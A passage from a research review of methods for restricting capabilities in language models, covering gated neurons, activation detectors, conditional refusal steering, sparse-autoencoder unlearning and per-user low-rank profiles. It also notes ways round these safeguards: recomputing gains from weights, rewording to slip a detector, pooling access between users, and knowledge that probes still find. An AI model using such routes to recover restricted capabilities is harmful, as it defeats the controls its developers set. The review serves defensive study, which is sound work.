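In this formula, a is the average square of the matrix's contribution to the neuron, b measures how well that contribution matches the part of the target that the other matrices don't supply, and α is a threshold. With a = 2 and α = 0.2, b = 1 gives a gain of 0.4, while b = 0.1 falls below the threshold and gives a gain of zero. During training, the algorithm finds the gains on one set of examples and then adjusts the shared weights on another. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network handles any task by calculating new gains.

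Njupoun and colleagues trained such networks on a series of two-way choices, like telling a 1 from a 2 and then a 3 from a 4. With 64 examples to set the gains, the network scored 97.8% on the digit tasks it had learned. An ordinary network scored 30.1%, and one with weight stabilisation scored 45.6%. The comparison may overstate the gated network's advantage, since it gets labelled examples of the task at test time.

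With the same frozen weights, the network could also perform tasks that were never in the training series. Accuracy was 95.6% on new pairings of familiar digits, such as 1 against 4, and 85.1% on a task held out of training entirely. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 photographs were 89.5% and 64.3%. On the digits, the gains were nearly identical for tasks with the same classes and very different for tasks with no class in common.

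These results are discouraging for anyone trying to restrict a capability. A developer could delete the gains for one task, but anyone with the weights and a few labelled examples could recalculate them. Blocking the network from telling 1 from 4 would also achieve little if it could build that ability from the parts it uses for permitted pairs. However, these networks were trained to adapt this quickly, so recovering a mask from a network like WSN could take more work.

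### From remembering tasks to restricting them

All these experiments use tasks with clear boundaries. Most are small image-classification problems, and the methods of Masse, Serrà and Özdenizci need a correct task label at test time. Masse and colleagues write that their method can't identify the current task, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes inferring the task as difficult. The method of Njupoun and colleagues doesn't need a label, but it does need examples with correct answers, which a chatbot doesn't receive with each request.

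Task-specific neurons can form without a task label. In *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained networks on five shuffled-digit tasks in a row. With dropout, many neurons were active in some tasks and silent in others, and accuracy on the first task was 88.2% after all five, compared with 60.6% without dropout. The dropout networks also learned more slowly with each new task, which may explain part of the difference. The finding fits Pochinkov and Schoots's suspicion that dropout makes a language model's neurons specialise, although shuffled images differ from each other much more than code differs from prose.

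The biggest obstacle to using these methods on a language model is that it learns many abilities at once. Özdenizci and colleagues can reset the right weights because they trained their network on one task at a time, each with its own data. A language model learns virology from papers, textbooks and news stories scattered among billions of other documents, and it also learns chemistry, statistics and English from many of those documents. To keep a comparable record of which weights are used for virology, a developer would have to decide what counts as virology before training starts.

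## Direct comparisons of pruning and conditional intervention

Most developers start from a pretrained language model, so they have to work with its existing neurons. Li and colleagues compared selective pruning on such models with two methods of their own, Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection, which act only on suspect inputs.

They object to pruning because many neurons are polysemantic. In Gemma-2B, they recorded which tokens activated each neuron on Python tasks and on the school math word problems in GSM8K, then had GPT-4 sort the tokens into categories. Two example neurons were highly active on programming keywords, operators and brackets, but were also active on numbers. Deleting these neurons to remove programming ability could therefore damage arithmetic.

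### Neuron Adjust

Neuron Adjust works on a neuron's pre-activation, the number it computes before the activation function σ. The method has four steps:

1. Run the forget set and the retain set through the model. For each neuron, fit one normal distribution (a bell curve) to its pre-activations on the forget set, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and another to those on the retain set, with μ_r and σ_r.
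2. Rank the neurons by μ_f − μ_r and select the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3%.
3. When a selected neuron produces a value v on a new input, calculate how likely v is under each curve. Call the results p_f and p_r.
4. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, keep v. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), replace v with

v' = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Suppose a neuron's values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the forget set, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on the retain set. A value of 5 has a likelihood of 0.24 under the forget curve and 0.009 under the retain curve, so the method replaces it about 97% of the time. Since 5 is one standard deviation above the forget mean, the new value is one standard deviation below the retain mean, or −2.

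Shifting the value to the retain curve alone would have given +2. Li and colleagues also flip the sign as an extra penalty, which gives −2. Because a bell curve is symmetric, −2 is as normal a value for permitted text as +2, so later layers still receive a familiar input. But the flip reverses the neuron's signal about the forbidden input.

Neuron Adjust uses each selected neuron as a separate detector of forbidden text, without classifying the request as a whole. These detectors can be inaccurate. If the two curves have equal standard deviations and their means are one standard deviation apart, 31% of the neuron's values on permitted text fall on the forbidden side, and the method changes more than half of those. If the means are four standard deviations apart, 2% fall on the forbidden side.

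### Key Space Detection

Key Space Detection is the detector, mentioned earlier, that draws a box around a layer's forget-set activations. Li and colleagues record these at the last token of each question. The mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron i define the box:

μ_i − ασ_i < a_i < μ_i + ασ_i, for every neuron i

where a_i is the neuron's activation on a new input and α sets the size of the box. If the activations fall inside the box at any step while the model is answering, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

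The main argument for this method is that neurons work together, so a combination of activations identifies a skill better than any single activation. An input outside the box runs through an unchanged network, so the method cannot harm performance on it. Mathematics and Python questions form tighter clusters in deeper layers, and in most layers the centres of the two clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions. Setting up either method on Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on one graphics card.

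Requiring every neuron to be within its range keeps unrelated inputs out of the box, but it also lets a forbidden question through if a single neuron is outside its range. An attacker would need a wording that pushes just one of thousands of neurons far enough from its mean. Li and colleagues didn't test reworded or adversarial questions.

### Results for mathematics, Python and languages

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues removed mathematics from Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B while trying to keep Python, and then did the reverse. They measured mathematics on GSM8K, Python on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and general ability on MMLU. They describe the mathematics and Python results the same way for all four models. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, they removed one language at a time and tested reading comprehension in seven languages.

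| Skill removed | Selective pruning | Neuron Adjust | Key Space Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Removes mathematics and keeps Python | Removes more as it adjusts more neurons, with a slight loss in Python | Removes the most, with negligible loss in Python |
| Python | Produces nonsense, even with 0.01% of neurons deleted | Does better than pruning | Does better than pruning |
| One language | Not tested | Works well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic harms other languages | Lowers most target languages by over 60% and the others by under 12% |

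For most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered performance on the forbidden skill by more than 80% of its original level, and performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust also had little effect on MMLU. In another test, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B a box for each of the two skills. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K, from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP, and from 64.9% to 64.8% on MMLU.

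Pruning's failure on Python is striking because 0.01% of the feed-forward neurons is only a few dozen in models of this size. Neuron Adjust changed up to 300 times as many without garbling the output. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and Python share neurons. That would explain a loss of mathematical ability, but it doesn't explain nonsensical output very well. The score may instead have selected one of the few neurons that are vital to everything the model does, like those Qin and colleagues found. Li and colleagues report no matched random control that could distinguish these explanations.

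The retain set may also have contributed to the collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots used general text, so their score protected any neuron that mattered to ordinary prose. Li and colleagues scored neurons on Python tasks against mathematics problems, which cover much less of what a model does. Their result is good evidence that selective pruning can fail badly with a narrow retain set, but weaker evidence that pruning can't remove Python from these models, since a broader retain set or a rule that spares vital neurons might prevent the collapse.

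### Detecting a skill or detecting a dataset

Selective pruning and Key Space Detection both produce low accuracy on the forbidden task, but Key Space Detection makes the model refuse the task without removing the capability, so turning off the check would return Llama-3-70B to 47.5% accuracy on GSM8K.

A blocked question always counts as wrong, so all the remaining accuracy comes from questions the detector missed. The 8.1% left on GSM8K is about 17% of the original score, so the detector blocked about 83% of the problems the model could otherwise solve. For Python, it blocked about 99%. A text classifier placed in front of the model would get the same scores if it blocked the same questions and returned the same error message.

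Li and colleagues also tested Python on MBPP+, which runs each program through 35 times as many checks. The extra checks make the test stricter for a model that still writes programs, but not for Key Space Detection, because a refusal fails regardless of the number of checks. Its score was again 0.5%.

Li and colleagues also gave Key Space Detection an advantage by choosing α, which sets the size of the box, so that the method would forget at least as much as the best setting of Neuron Adjust. Its lead in forgetting partly reflects that choice. The comparison of what each method preserved is more informative, and Key Space Detection did better there too.

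Li and colleagues built each box from a dataset's training questions and tested it on other questions from the same dataset, so a detector could achieve these results by recognising the dataset's style instead of the skill. MMLU happens to provide a check, because at least four of its 57 subjects are mathematics. If the box for mathematics had blocked all four, and the model normally scored about 40% on them, the MMLU average would have dropped by almost 3 points, but it dropped by only 0.1. The box therefore seems to have let most of those questions through, perhaps because they are multiple-choice and come after five worked examples.

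The language experiment supports the same conclusion. MMLU is in English, but removing each language, including English, lowered MMLU scores by less than 5%. A model that had lost its English could not have done so well. Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection probably removed something closer to the ability to answer one kind of English reading question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can only remove what a dataset captures, and that a box may also block unrelated inputs if the forbidden ones form an irregular shape.

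### The same intervention with and without a gate

To measure what a gate contributes, researchers have to apply the same intervention with and without it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, although they controlled a behaviour instead of removing a capability. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to bring out some behaviour, in this case refusal. Their conditional version computes

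h' = h + f(s) × k × v

where h is the stream at one layer, v is the refusal vector and k sets its strength. The number s measures how closely h aligns with a "condition vector" that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The function f is 1 if s falls on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The system checks the condition once, on the prompt, and then either adds v throughout the answer or leaves the model alone.

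Lee and colleagues tested seven chat models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, no vector | Harmful, always on | Harmful, gated | Harmless, no vector | Harmless, always on | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Danube 3 | 46% | 77% | 70% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
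| OLMo | 53% | 93% | 86% | 5% | 90% | 6% |
| Zephyr | 36% | 99% | 88% | 0% | 95% | 7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 92% | 2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26% | 99% | 83% | 2% | 99% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 81% | 3% |

In the first six models, the gate kept 76% to 83% of the refusals the vector added for harmful prompts, but only about 1% to 7% of those it added for harmless ones. The larger Qwen model already refused most harmful prompts, so the vector could add few refusals. The vector was the same in both versions, so the gate must account for the difference. The models still had whatever knowledge the harmful prompts asked for.

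Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made a similar comparison on dangerous knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. In a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, they selected features that were much more active on papers related to biological weapons than on Wikipedia text. For each input they then calculated

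ρ = the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active

If ρ was above a threshold that only 5% of the Wikipedia passages exceeded, the system set every selected feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it changed nothing. The static alternative, from earlier work by Eoin Farrell and co-authors, sets a selected feature to a negative value wherever it is active, regardless of the rest of the passage.

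Muhamed and colleagues tested the choice of features and the use of a gate separately. When both methods used static intervention, their way of choosing features lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 8% more on average than Farrell's, with a similar reduction in MMLU accuracy. When they used their own features and compared static with gated intervention, strong static intervention removed the biology knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. The gated version kept more than 99% of the MMLU score and removed at least as much biology knowledge.

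They also searched for the best setting of each complete method that kept at least 99% of the MMLU score. On biology questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6% with the gated method and 59.2% with Farrell's static method. The gated setting changed 20 features and set them to −500, while the static one changed five and set them to −200. A gate can therefore allow a larger and harsher intervention within the same limit on MMLU loss. However, the MMLU questions in this test came from history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the scores don't show how either method affected ordinary biology.

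Muhamed and colleagues also prove a condition under which gating must be better. Static intervention affects every input with ρ above 0, while the gate affects only those with ρ above a threshold τ. The two differ only on inputs where

0 < ρ ≤ τ

If some permitted inputs fall in that range and no forbidden ones do, the gate affects as many forbidden inputs as pruning does and fewer permitted ones. If forbidden inputs also fall there, the gate does not affect them. The proof covers only the number of inputs the intervention affects, not how much it harms each one.

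Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, kept the gate and changed which units it controlled. Their units are single coordinates of the residual stream in a model's last four layers, selected because they vary most across the forget set. At every token, a small trained network multiplies each selected coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. In a test with questions about invented authors, these multipliers averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on the forget set and between 0.79 and 0.85 on the retain set. When Prenkaj and colleagues gated the same number of random coordinates in the same layers, the models answered the forbidden questions almost as well as before, so the choice of units matters even with a gate.

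Gating fewer units did not always do less damage to general usefulness. In Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, selecting the top 5% of coordinates gave a general usefulness score of 0.38, close to the original 0.41, but selecting only the top 1% reduced it to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues attribute such results to training, which closed the remaining gates more tightly to make up for the missing ones.

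### An experiment with a fixed set of neurons

No published study appears to have compared switching off a set of feed-forward neurons for every input with switching off the same neurons only on a signal. The experiment by Muhamed and colleagues comes closest, but its gated version changes the selected features on every token of a flagged input, while its static version changes them only where they are active. Both versions also push features to large negative values instead of switching them off.

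A clean experiment would compare neurons chosen by the selective pruning score with random neurons matched to them by layer and typical activation. Researchers would switch off each set permanently in one version of the model and only under a task signal in another, using the same replacement value in both. They would then test the forbidden task, neighbouring subjects and distant subjects with questions not used to choose the neurons.

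If the gate makes one decision per request, researchers can do much of this experiment without building a gated model. A gated model gives the same answer as the pruned model when the gate closes and the same answer as the original when it stays open. Researchers can therefore calculate its score from both models' answers to a set of questions and a detector's classification of each question. The same data would show whether the detector tends to miss the questions that the model answers best.

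Experiments would need to test requests that mix permitted and forbidden material. If the gate turns the neurons off halfway through a conversation, attention layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens, which the model processed with the neurons on. The gated model might then perform the forbidden task better than the pruned model does. A gate that turns the neurons on and off token by token raises the same problem within a single answer.

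Researchers should also repeat the comparison with neuron lists of different lengths, because the best list for pruning is probably too short for a gate. Collateral damage limits how many neurons a developer can delete permanently, but a gate that rarely misfires could switch off many more. In an extreme case, deleting a few dozen neurons garbled Li and colleagues' models and made them useless. A gate could switch off the same neurons for Python questions alone, and the damage to mathematics would then depend on how often the gate misfired.

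## Per-request gating inside one set of weights

AI companies already give some users more capable systems than others, mostly by changing the safeguards around a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it also offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Every request to such a system runs the full network, and the safeguards control only the inputs and outputs. Rauba and colleagues designed Nested Least-Privilege Networks, which change how much of the network runs, so one set of weights can act as a weaker model for one request and a stronger model for the next. They do this by lowering the rank of weight matrices instead of switching off neurons.

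### How a lower rank limits a layer

The design builds on work by Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, who wanted a model that could run more cheaply on easy questions. They replace a weight matrix W with a product of two matrices:

W(g) = B_g · A_g

Here A_g is the first g rows of a matrix A, B_g is the first g columns of a matrix B, and g is the rank. Applied to an input x, the product is a sum of g components:

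W(g) · x = (a_1 · x) b_1 + (a_2 · x) b_2 + … + (a_g · x) b_g

where a_i is a row of A and b_i is a column of B. Each component measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. In the simplest case, A and B are both the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. For the input (3, 5), the output is (3, 5) at rank 2 and (3, 0) at rank 1.

At rank g, the layer can produce only combinations of b_1 to b_g. Lowering the rank never adds possible outputs, and it removes some if the rows of A are independent, as they almost always are in practice. The layer's inputs and outputs keep their length, so the method also works on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

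This guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because dropping a component that pushes the model towards a wrong answer can make the model more accurate. The guarantee also applies to one matrix at a time, while the residual stream carries information past a restricted layer to later ones. Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated querying can't recover a suppressed capability unless the system grants a higher rank, but they caution that adaptive prompting may recover it.

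### Training a model to work at every rank

Cutting an ordinary model down to a lower rank usually ruins it, because its weights have learned to work together at full rank. When Rauba and colleagues split the matrices of two small language models into ordered components by a standard method and dropped the last ones, perplexity rose steeply long before the rank was low. They therefore trained the components further. Each training step runs the same text at full rank R and at a randomly chosen lower rank r, then adjusts the shared weights to reduce

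e^(−s_R) · L_R + s_R + e^(−s_r) · L_r + s_r

where L_R and L_r are the two losses, and s_R and s_r are learned numbers that balance them. For a given loss L, the best s makes the factor e^(−s) equal to 1/L. A loss of 4 at the lower rank therefore gets a weight of 1/4, and a loss of 2 at full rank gets a weight of 1/2. Without this balancing, the large losses at low ranks could dominate training.

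Training at two ranks greatly improves a network's performance at lower ranks. In an image-classification test, Rauba and van der Schaar found that a network trained only at full rank scored 87% at that rank but averaged 48% at lower ranks. Adding the loss at a second rank raised the lower-rank average to 79% and the full-rank score to 88%. Each training step takes at most about twice the compute of an ordinary one, and a single run makes all the ranks usable.

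The training tends to put what is useful at every rank into the first components, but it doesn't sort components by subject. A gate can only drop components from the end of the list, so it can't remove an early component that is used for chemistry while keeping the later ones. To restrict one subject, a developer has to find matrices whose later components matter more to that subject than to others.

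### Choosing a rank for each request

In this design, the allocator sets a rank, and the enforcer runs the layers at that rank. The monitor's signals could include facts about the user, but Rauba and colleagues used only the prompt in these experiments. They compared several allocators on a task where the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B had to judge whether a string of brackets was balanced. Longer and more deeply nested strings made the task harder.

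Two of the allocators start at the lowest rank and check the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, one allocator tries the next rank up and the other switches directly to full rank. The table gives averages over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Allocator | Average rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 2,048 | 99% |
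| Always lowest rank | 128 | 87% |
| One fixed rank, chosen to meet the target | 469 | 91% |
| Step up while uncertain | 240 | 90% |
| Jump to full rank if uncertain | 315 | 90% |

As the rank fell, accuracy dropped first on hard strings and stayed close to perfect on easy ones. Raising the rank step by step while the model was uncertain therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as using one fixed rank, with an average rank about half as large, though it required running the model several times on difficult strings.

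A model can still perform well at low rank. Llama-3.2-1B scored 98% on the brackets at a sixteenth of its full rank, so the restriction removed almost none of that ability. Rauba and colleagues describe rank as a proxy for privilege and don't assume that any particular rank corresponds to a capability.

Raising the rank when the model is uncertain also makes little sense for a forbidden task, because the hardest requests then get the most computation. A developer who wanted to restrict virology would need to cap the rank regardless of the model's uncertainty, for example based on the user's credentials.

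The enforcer can fail even when the allocator makes the right decision. For example, language models often save intermediate results for reuse, and results computed for a cleared user might reach someone else. Huang and Singh tested their own gate, which controls an added set of modules, against 64 scenarios that included forged permissions and saved results from other users. None of the 96 events that should have been blocked ran a restricted module. When they put an ordinary low-rank adapter behind a similar gate, parts of it still ran 1,225 times on requests that should have excluded it. That was 0.04% of the count for permitted requests, but sensors on the modules could detect it.

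### Suppressing chemistry and biology

The bracket experiments lower the rank throughout the model, which weakens every ability that needs a higher rank. To restrict particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues converted the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained them on about a billion tokens of general text, and lowered the rank of one matrix at a time. Most changes barely affected MMLU scores, but a few clearly harmed some subjects and not others. Lowering the rank of the matrices that write a layer's result back to the residual stream usually had the largest and most persistent effects.

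They then searched for combinations that would lower the forbidden subjects and preserve the rest. A combination's score was

average permitted accuracy − 2 × average forbidden accuracy − penalty

The penalty was 100 times the amount by which any permitted subject's accuracy loss exceeded one percentage point. If one permitted subject lost 3 points, the penalty was 100 × 0.02 = 2, equal to the gain from reducing forbidden accuracy from 100% to zero. The search started from a shortlist of 20 matrices, added restrictions one at a time and kept the eight best combinations at each stage.

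The search found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed chemistry and biology together. The main text reports no degradation in other measures, although the abstract mentions "limited collateral degradation". Many combinations worked, which suggests a developer would have some choice. It also means the search had many chances to find a combination that happened to do well on the test questions. The follow-up study measured how much that matters.

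### A profile for each user

Vanagas, who also worked on the earlier study, and colleagues give each user a profile, a list that sets the rank of every adjustable matrix. Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 feed-forward layers with three matrices each, so 84 matrices in total. With ten possible ranks per matrix, there are 10^84 possible profiles. The operator links a profile to the user's identity and applies it to all of that user's requests, so the experiments don't depend on a detector recognising forbidden questions.

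They also changed the training to suit these profiles, which restrict only a few matrices. In half the steps, the lower-rank run used one rank throughout the model, as before. In the other half, it restricted one to three randomly chosen matrices, each to its own rank.

Vanagas and colleagues wanted to suppress performance on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity questions from WMDP while preserving it on seven MMLU subjects. Testing all 10^84 profiles is impossible, so they first estimated how much each component contributes to the margin, the amount by which the right answer leads the wrong ones. If the last three components of a matrix contribute 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, dropping all three should reduce the margin by 0.3, while dropping only the last should raise it by 0.2. One forward and one backward pass through the network give these estimates for all the matrices and ranks.

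The estimates predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of validation cases, but the larger the restriction, the more they underestimated its effect. The search therefore measured 24 matrices at four ranks each, built combinations from them, and checked the perplexity of 40 shortlisted combinations.

A comparison of shortlists raises doubts about how much the search revealed about individual subjects. On the questions used for the search, the standard method lowered chemistry accuracy from 52.8% to 38.0%. It chose the same profile using only measured effects, without the estimates. A random shortlist achieved 71% of that drop but required 2.8 times as many evaluations. Even a shortlist of the matrices that seemed least specific to the target lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, half as much as the standard method. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that many parts of the network can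 disrupt chemistry. Some of the drop may also have come from fitting the profile to the search questions.

### What happened on held-out questions

To find out how much of each result came from such fitting, Vanagas and colleagues tested the chosen profiles on the half of each benchmark they had kept out of the search. They used that half only once. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unrestricted model, in percentage points. The neighbouring subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science.

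| Subject the profile targets | Target, search half | Target, held-out half | Neighbouring subjects, search half | Neighbouring subjects, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −7.5 | −3.8 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Chemistry | −16.0 | −5.3 | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| Cybersecurity | −3.4 | +1.0 | +2.3 | −0.6 |

On new questions, suppression fell by about half in biology and by two-thirds in chemistry, and it disappeared in cybersecurity. All three profiles seemed to improve the neighbouring subjects on the half of the questions used for the search, but they harmed those subjects on new questions. Luck on the search questions had made the suppression look stronger than it was and hidden the harm.

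The remaining effects are small. The unrestricted model scored 40.1 points above guessing on the held-out biology questions, and the biology profile removed less than a tenth of that margin. The chemistry profile removed 23% of the model's margin on chemistry questions, but the chemistry test is so small that this result depends on about a dozen answers.

The profiles were also much less specific than their names suggest. On held-out questions, all three lowered biology scores by 3.8 or 3.9 points and chemistry scores by 4.5 to 5.3 points, whichever subject they targeted. The cybersecurity profile therefore weakened biology and chemistry but not cybersecurity. The biology and chemistry profiles each lowered scores in distant subjects, such as philosophy and history, by 2.9 points, not much less than the loss in biology. These results suggest that the search could weaken the model slightly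 but had little control over which subject it weakened.

Other runs also lost much of their effect on questions not used in the search. A separate search on the same model lowered biology accuracy by 11.8 points on the search half and 8.0 points on the held-out half, about a fifth of the margin over guessing. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the drop in biology accuracy shrank from 10.1 to 6.1 points. The chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in the search but raised it by 4.1 points on new questions.

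Even before the final test, no profile suppressed cybersecurity without exceeding the limit of a 10% rise in perplexity. The profile in the table raises it by 12%. To investigate, Vanagas and colleagues restricted each of the 84 matrices on its own, at each of the nine lower ranks. Among the restrictions that stayed within the perplexity limit, a strong one reduced the cybersecurity margin by only 36% as much as the average for biology and chemistry.

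The gap between cybersecurity and biology disappeared in the comparison of matched questions described earlier, but chemistry was still unusually easy to disrupt. A prefix gate may still work poorly for cybersecurity if the relevant components come early in the list, or if the capability depends heavily on the attention layers. Vanagas and colleagues propose tests of both possibilities but haven't run them.

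### Combining two restrictions

An operator may need to bar one user from both biology and chemistry. The simplest way is to combine the two profiles by taking the lower rank for each matrix. The combined profile can harm permitted tasks even when neither profile does so alone.

Suppose the right answer to a permitted history question leads by a margin of 3, and each of two restrictions reduces the margin by 2. Under either restriction alone, the margin is 1 and the answer is still right. Under both, the margin is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong. If every permitted question had these margins, neither restriction alone would reduce accuracy, but the two together would reduce it to zero. An operator therefore can't put a useful upper limit on the combined damage by measuring the accuracy lost under each restriction alone.

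Qwen could answer 92 questions in the neighbouring subjects under each of the biology and chemistry profiles alone, and it lost only three of them when the two were combined. The loss was much clearer on SmolLM2, where no single profile changed accuracy in the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. Combinations of separately chosen profiles exceeded the perplexity limit in all 24 runs on Qwen and all four on SmolLM2. A single search aimed at all the forbidden subjects did find profiles within the limit, so an operator would do better to search for the combined restriction directly.

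Suppression is easier to combine, at least in theory. Vanagas and colleagues assume that lowering ranks never raises accuracy on the forbidden task, which they call monotone elicitation:

if profile c has no higher rank than profile c′ in any matrix, then accuracy(c) ≤ accuracy(c′)

A combined profile has no higher rank than either of its parents, so under this assumption its accuracy can't exceed that of the more restrictive parent. Adding a chemistry restriction could then never restore suppressed biology capability.

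The assumption does not always hold. Vanagas and colleagues measured 2,016 combinations of a matrix, a rank and a group of questions, and accuracy rose in 383 (19%), by as much as 4.3 points. Many of these rises may be noise, since most single changes in the earlier study had almost no effect. Others may be real, because a dropped component may have favoured a wrong answer.

However, the proof needs the assumption only for a combined profile and its parents, and it held fairly well in those cases. On held-out questions, no combination raised accuracy more than 2.4 points above its parent's level, and none of these rises was statistically significant. In most cases the combination lowered accuracy further. With all three profiles active, for example, biology accuracy fell by 6.1 points instead of 3.8, and chemistry accuracy by 9.0 instead of 5.3.

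On the search half, combining profiles had appeared to weaken suppression. Sixteen combinations suppressed significantly less than their parent profiles, by up to 11 points. The search had selected each parent for its large drop on those questions, and part of that drop was luck that the combined profile didn't share. On new questions, the parents lost this advantage and the apparent weakening disappeared.

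*Capability-Gated Language Models* is subtitled "Security Composes, Utility Does Not", but both effects may come from the same process. Each added restriction reduces margins, and the model loses more answers both on forbidden tasks, which improves security, and on permitted tasks, which reduces utility.

Users can also combine their access. If one user's profile restricts biology and another's restricts chemistry, they can send each question to whichever of them has the better model for it. Vanagas and colleagues therefore judge a group by a pooled profile that takes the higher rank for each matrix. Pooling two profiles that restrict entirely different matrices gives the unrestricted model. To keep a subject from two users who might cooperate, an operator has to restrict some of the same matrices in both profiles, and those shared restrictions have to be enough to suppress the subject.

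### Removing knowledge or masking it

A gated model may answer a question wrongly while its internal state still contains the right answer. Vanagas and colleagues call this masking and measure it by training a probe to read the answer from the model's final layer. The masking gap compares how far the model and the probe remain above chance:

masking gap = (probe accuracy − chance level) − (model accuracy − chance level)

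Because a probe may start out more or less accurate than the model, they also use a relative version, which subtracts the probe's loss of accuracy from the model's. If a gate lowers the model's accuracy by 10 points and the probe's by 2, the relative gap is 8 points and most of the effect is masking. If both fall by 10 points, the gap is zero and the loss looks like removal.

For comparison, they built a pure filter by shuffling the scores of the four answer letters after the network had finished. This makes the answers wrong without changing the state that the probe reads. On held-out questions, the gap for the biology profile was 13% of the filter's gap, compared with 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. They conclude that the gates "remove rather than mask", at least for the kind of probe they used.

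That conclusion applies only to the accuracy that the gates removed. The biology profile left the model with more than nine-tenths of its margin over guessing, so the probe had to lose only a few points for the gap to be close to zero. The cybersecurity profile suppressed nothing on new questions, so its gap can't show what a successful restriction would do. The chemistry probe was weak even on the unrestricted model, where it read the right answer 34.3% of the time, while the model gave the right answer 47.8% of the time.

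To measure the remaining knowledge a second way, Vanagas and colleagues trained a separate probe after each of the model's 28 blocks. They expected probe accuracy to drop at the restricted blocks if the gates were removing the knowledge there, but the probes could still read it after every gate and at the last layer. This is compatible with a small masking gap, since the model's answers and its internal state had both changed very little. Each profile restricted only four or five of the 84 matrices, so the rest of the network could supply most of what was missing. The gates seem to have removed a little of the knowledge and left most of it where the model could still use it.

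A larger cut in rank can remove a capability from both the model's answers and its internal activations. Rauba and colleagues told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of judging the brackets. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's accuracy fell to near chance, but a probe could still read the right judgement from its final layer. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe also fell to near chance, as did the model's accuracy when it was told to judge the brackets. This is good evidence that low rank can destroy a computation and not just hide it. But they lowered the rank throughout a model they had trained on this one task, so the experiment doesn't show that a gate could destroy the computation for one subject and spare the others.

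Vanagas and colleagues also hoped that an outside auditor could detect masking from a model's answers alone. They predicted that profiles with large masking gaps would lose some of their suppression when combined with others. Masking gap and lost suppression had a correlation of 0.88 on the search half. On the held-out half the correlation was −0.39, which was not statistically significant, and they reported the detector as a failure.

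A gated model may also be unable to keep its permitted abilities while leaving nothing for a probe to find. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows that, in certain realistic settings where the right label is uncertain, any representation that is useful for its intended task must leak information about something else. In these settings, users share a representation of their data instead of the raw records, so the recipient can examine the representation directly. Someone with only query access to a chatbot can't examine its internal state this way.

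Probes like those of Vanagas and colleagues can show that knowledge remains in a model, but a probe that finds nothing doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested probes on models that had been through NPO and RMU, two fine-tuning methods for removing knowledge. On a scale where 0 matches the reference model without the facts and 1 means the facts are fully present, probes in the middle of one model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for NPO and 0.00 for RMU. Although the knowledge seemed to be gone, the models still retained whatever makes relearning fast.

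## Training a network so that capabilities can be switched off

Pruning and rank gating both depend on ordinary training having separated a model's capabilities, and often it separates them very little. A developer who controls the training run can instead choose a set of neurons in advance and train the network to concentrate a capability in them. The developer can then delete those neurons or switch them off for some users.

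### Data filtering as the standard

Researchers usually compare these methods with data filtering, which removes the forbidden material before training. A model trained on filtered data has little hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to train it on the subject.

Filtering works only if the developer can identify the material to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for hazardous biology. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A user can also paste the missing information into a filtered model's prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to share this weakness.

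### Gradient routing

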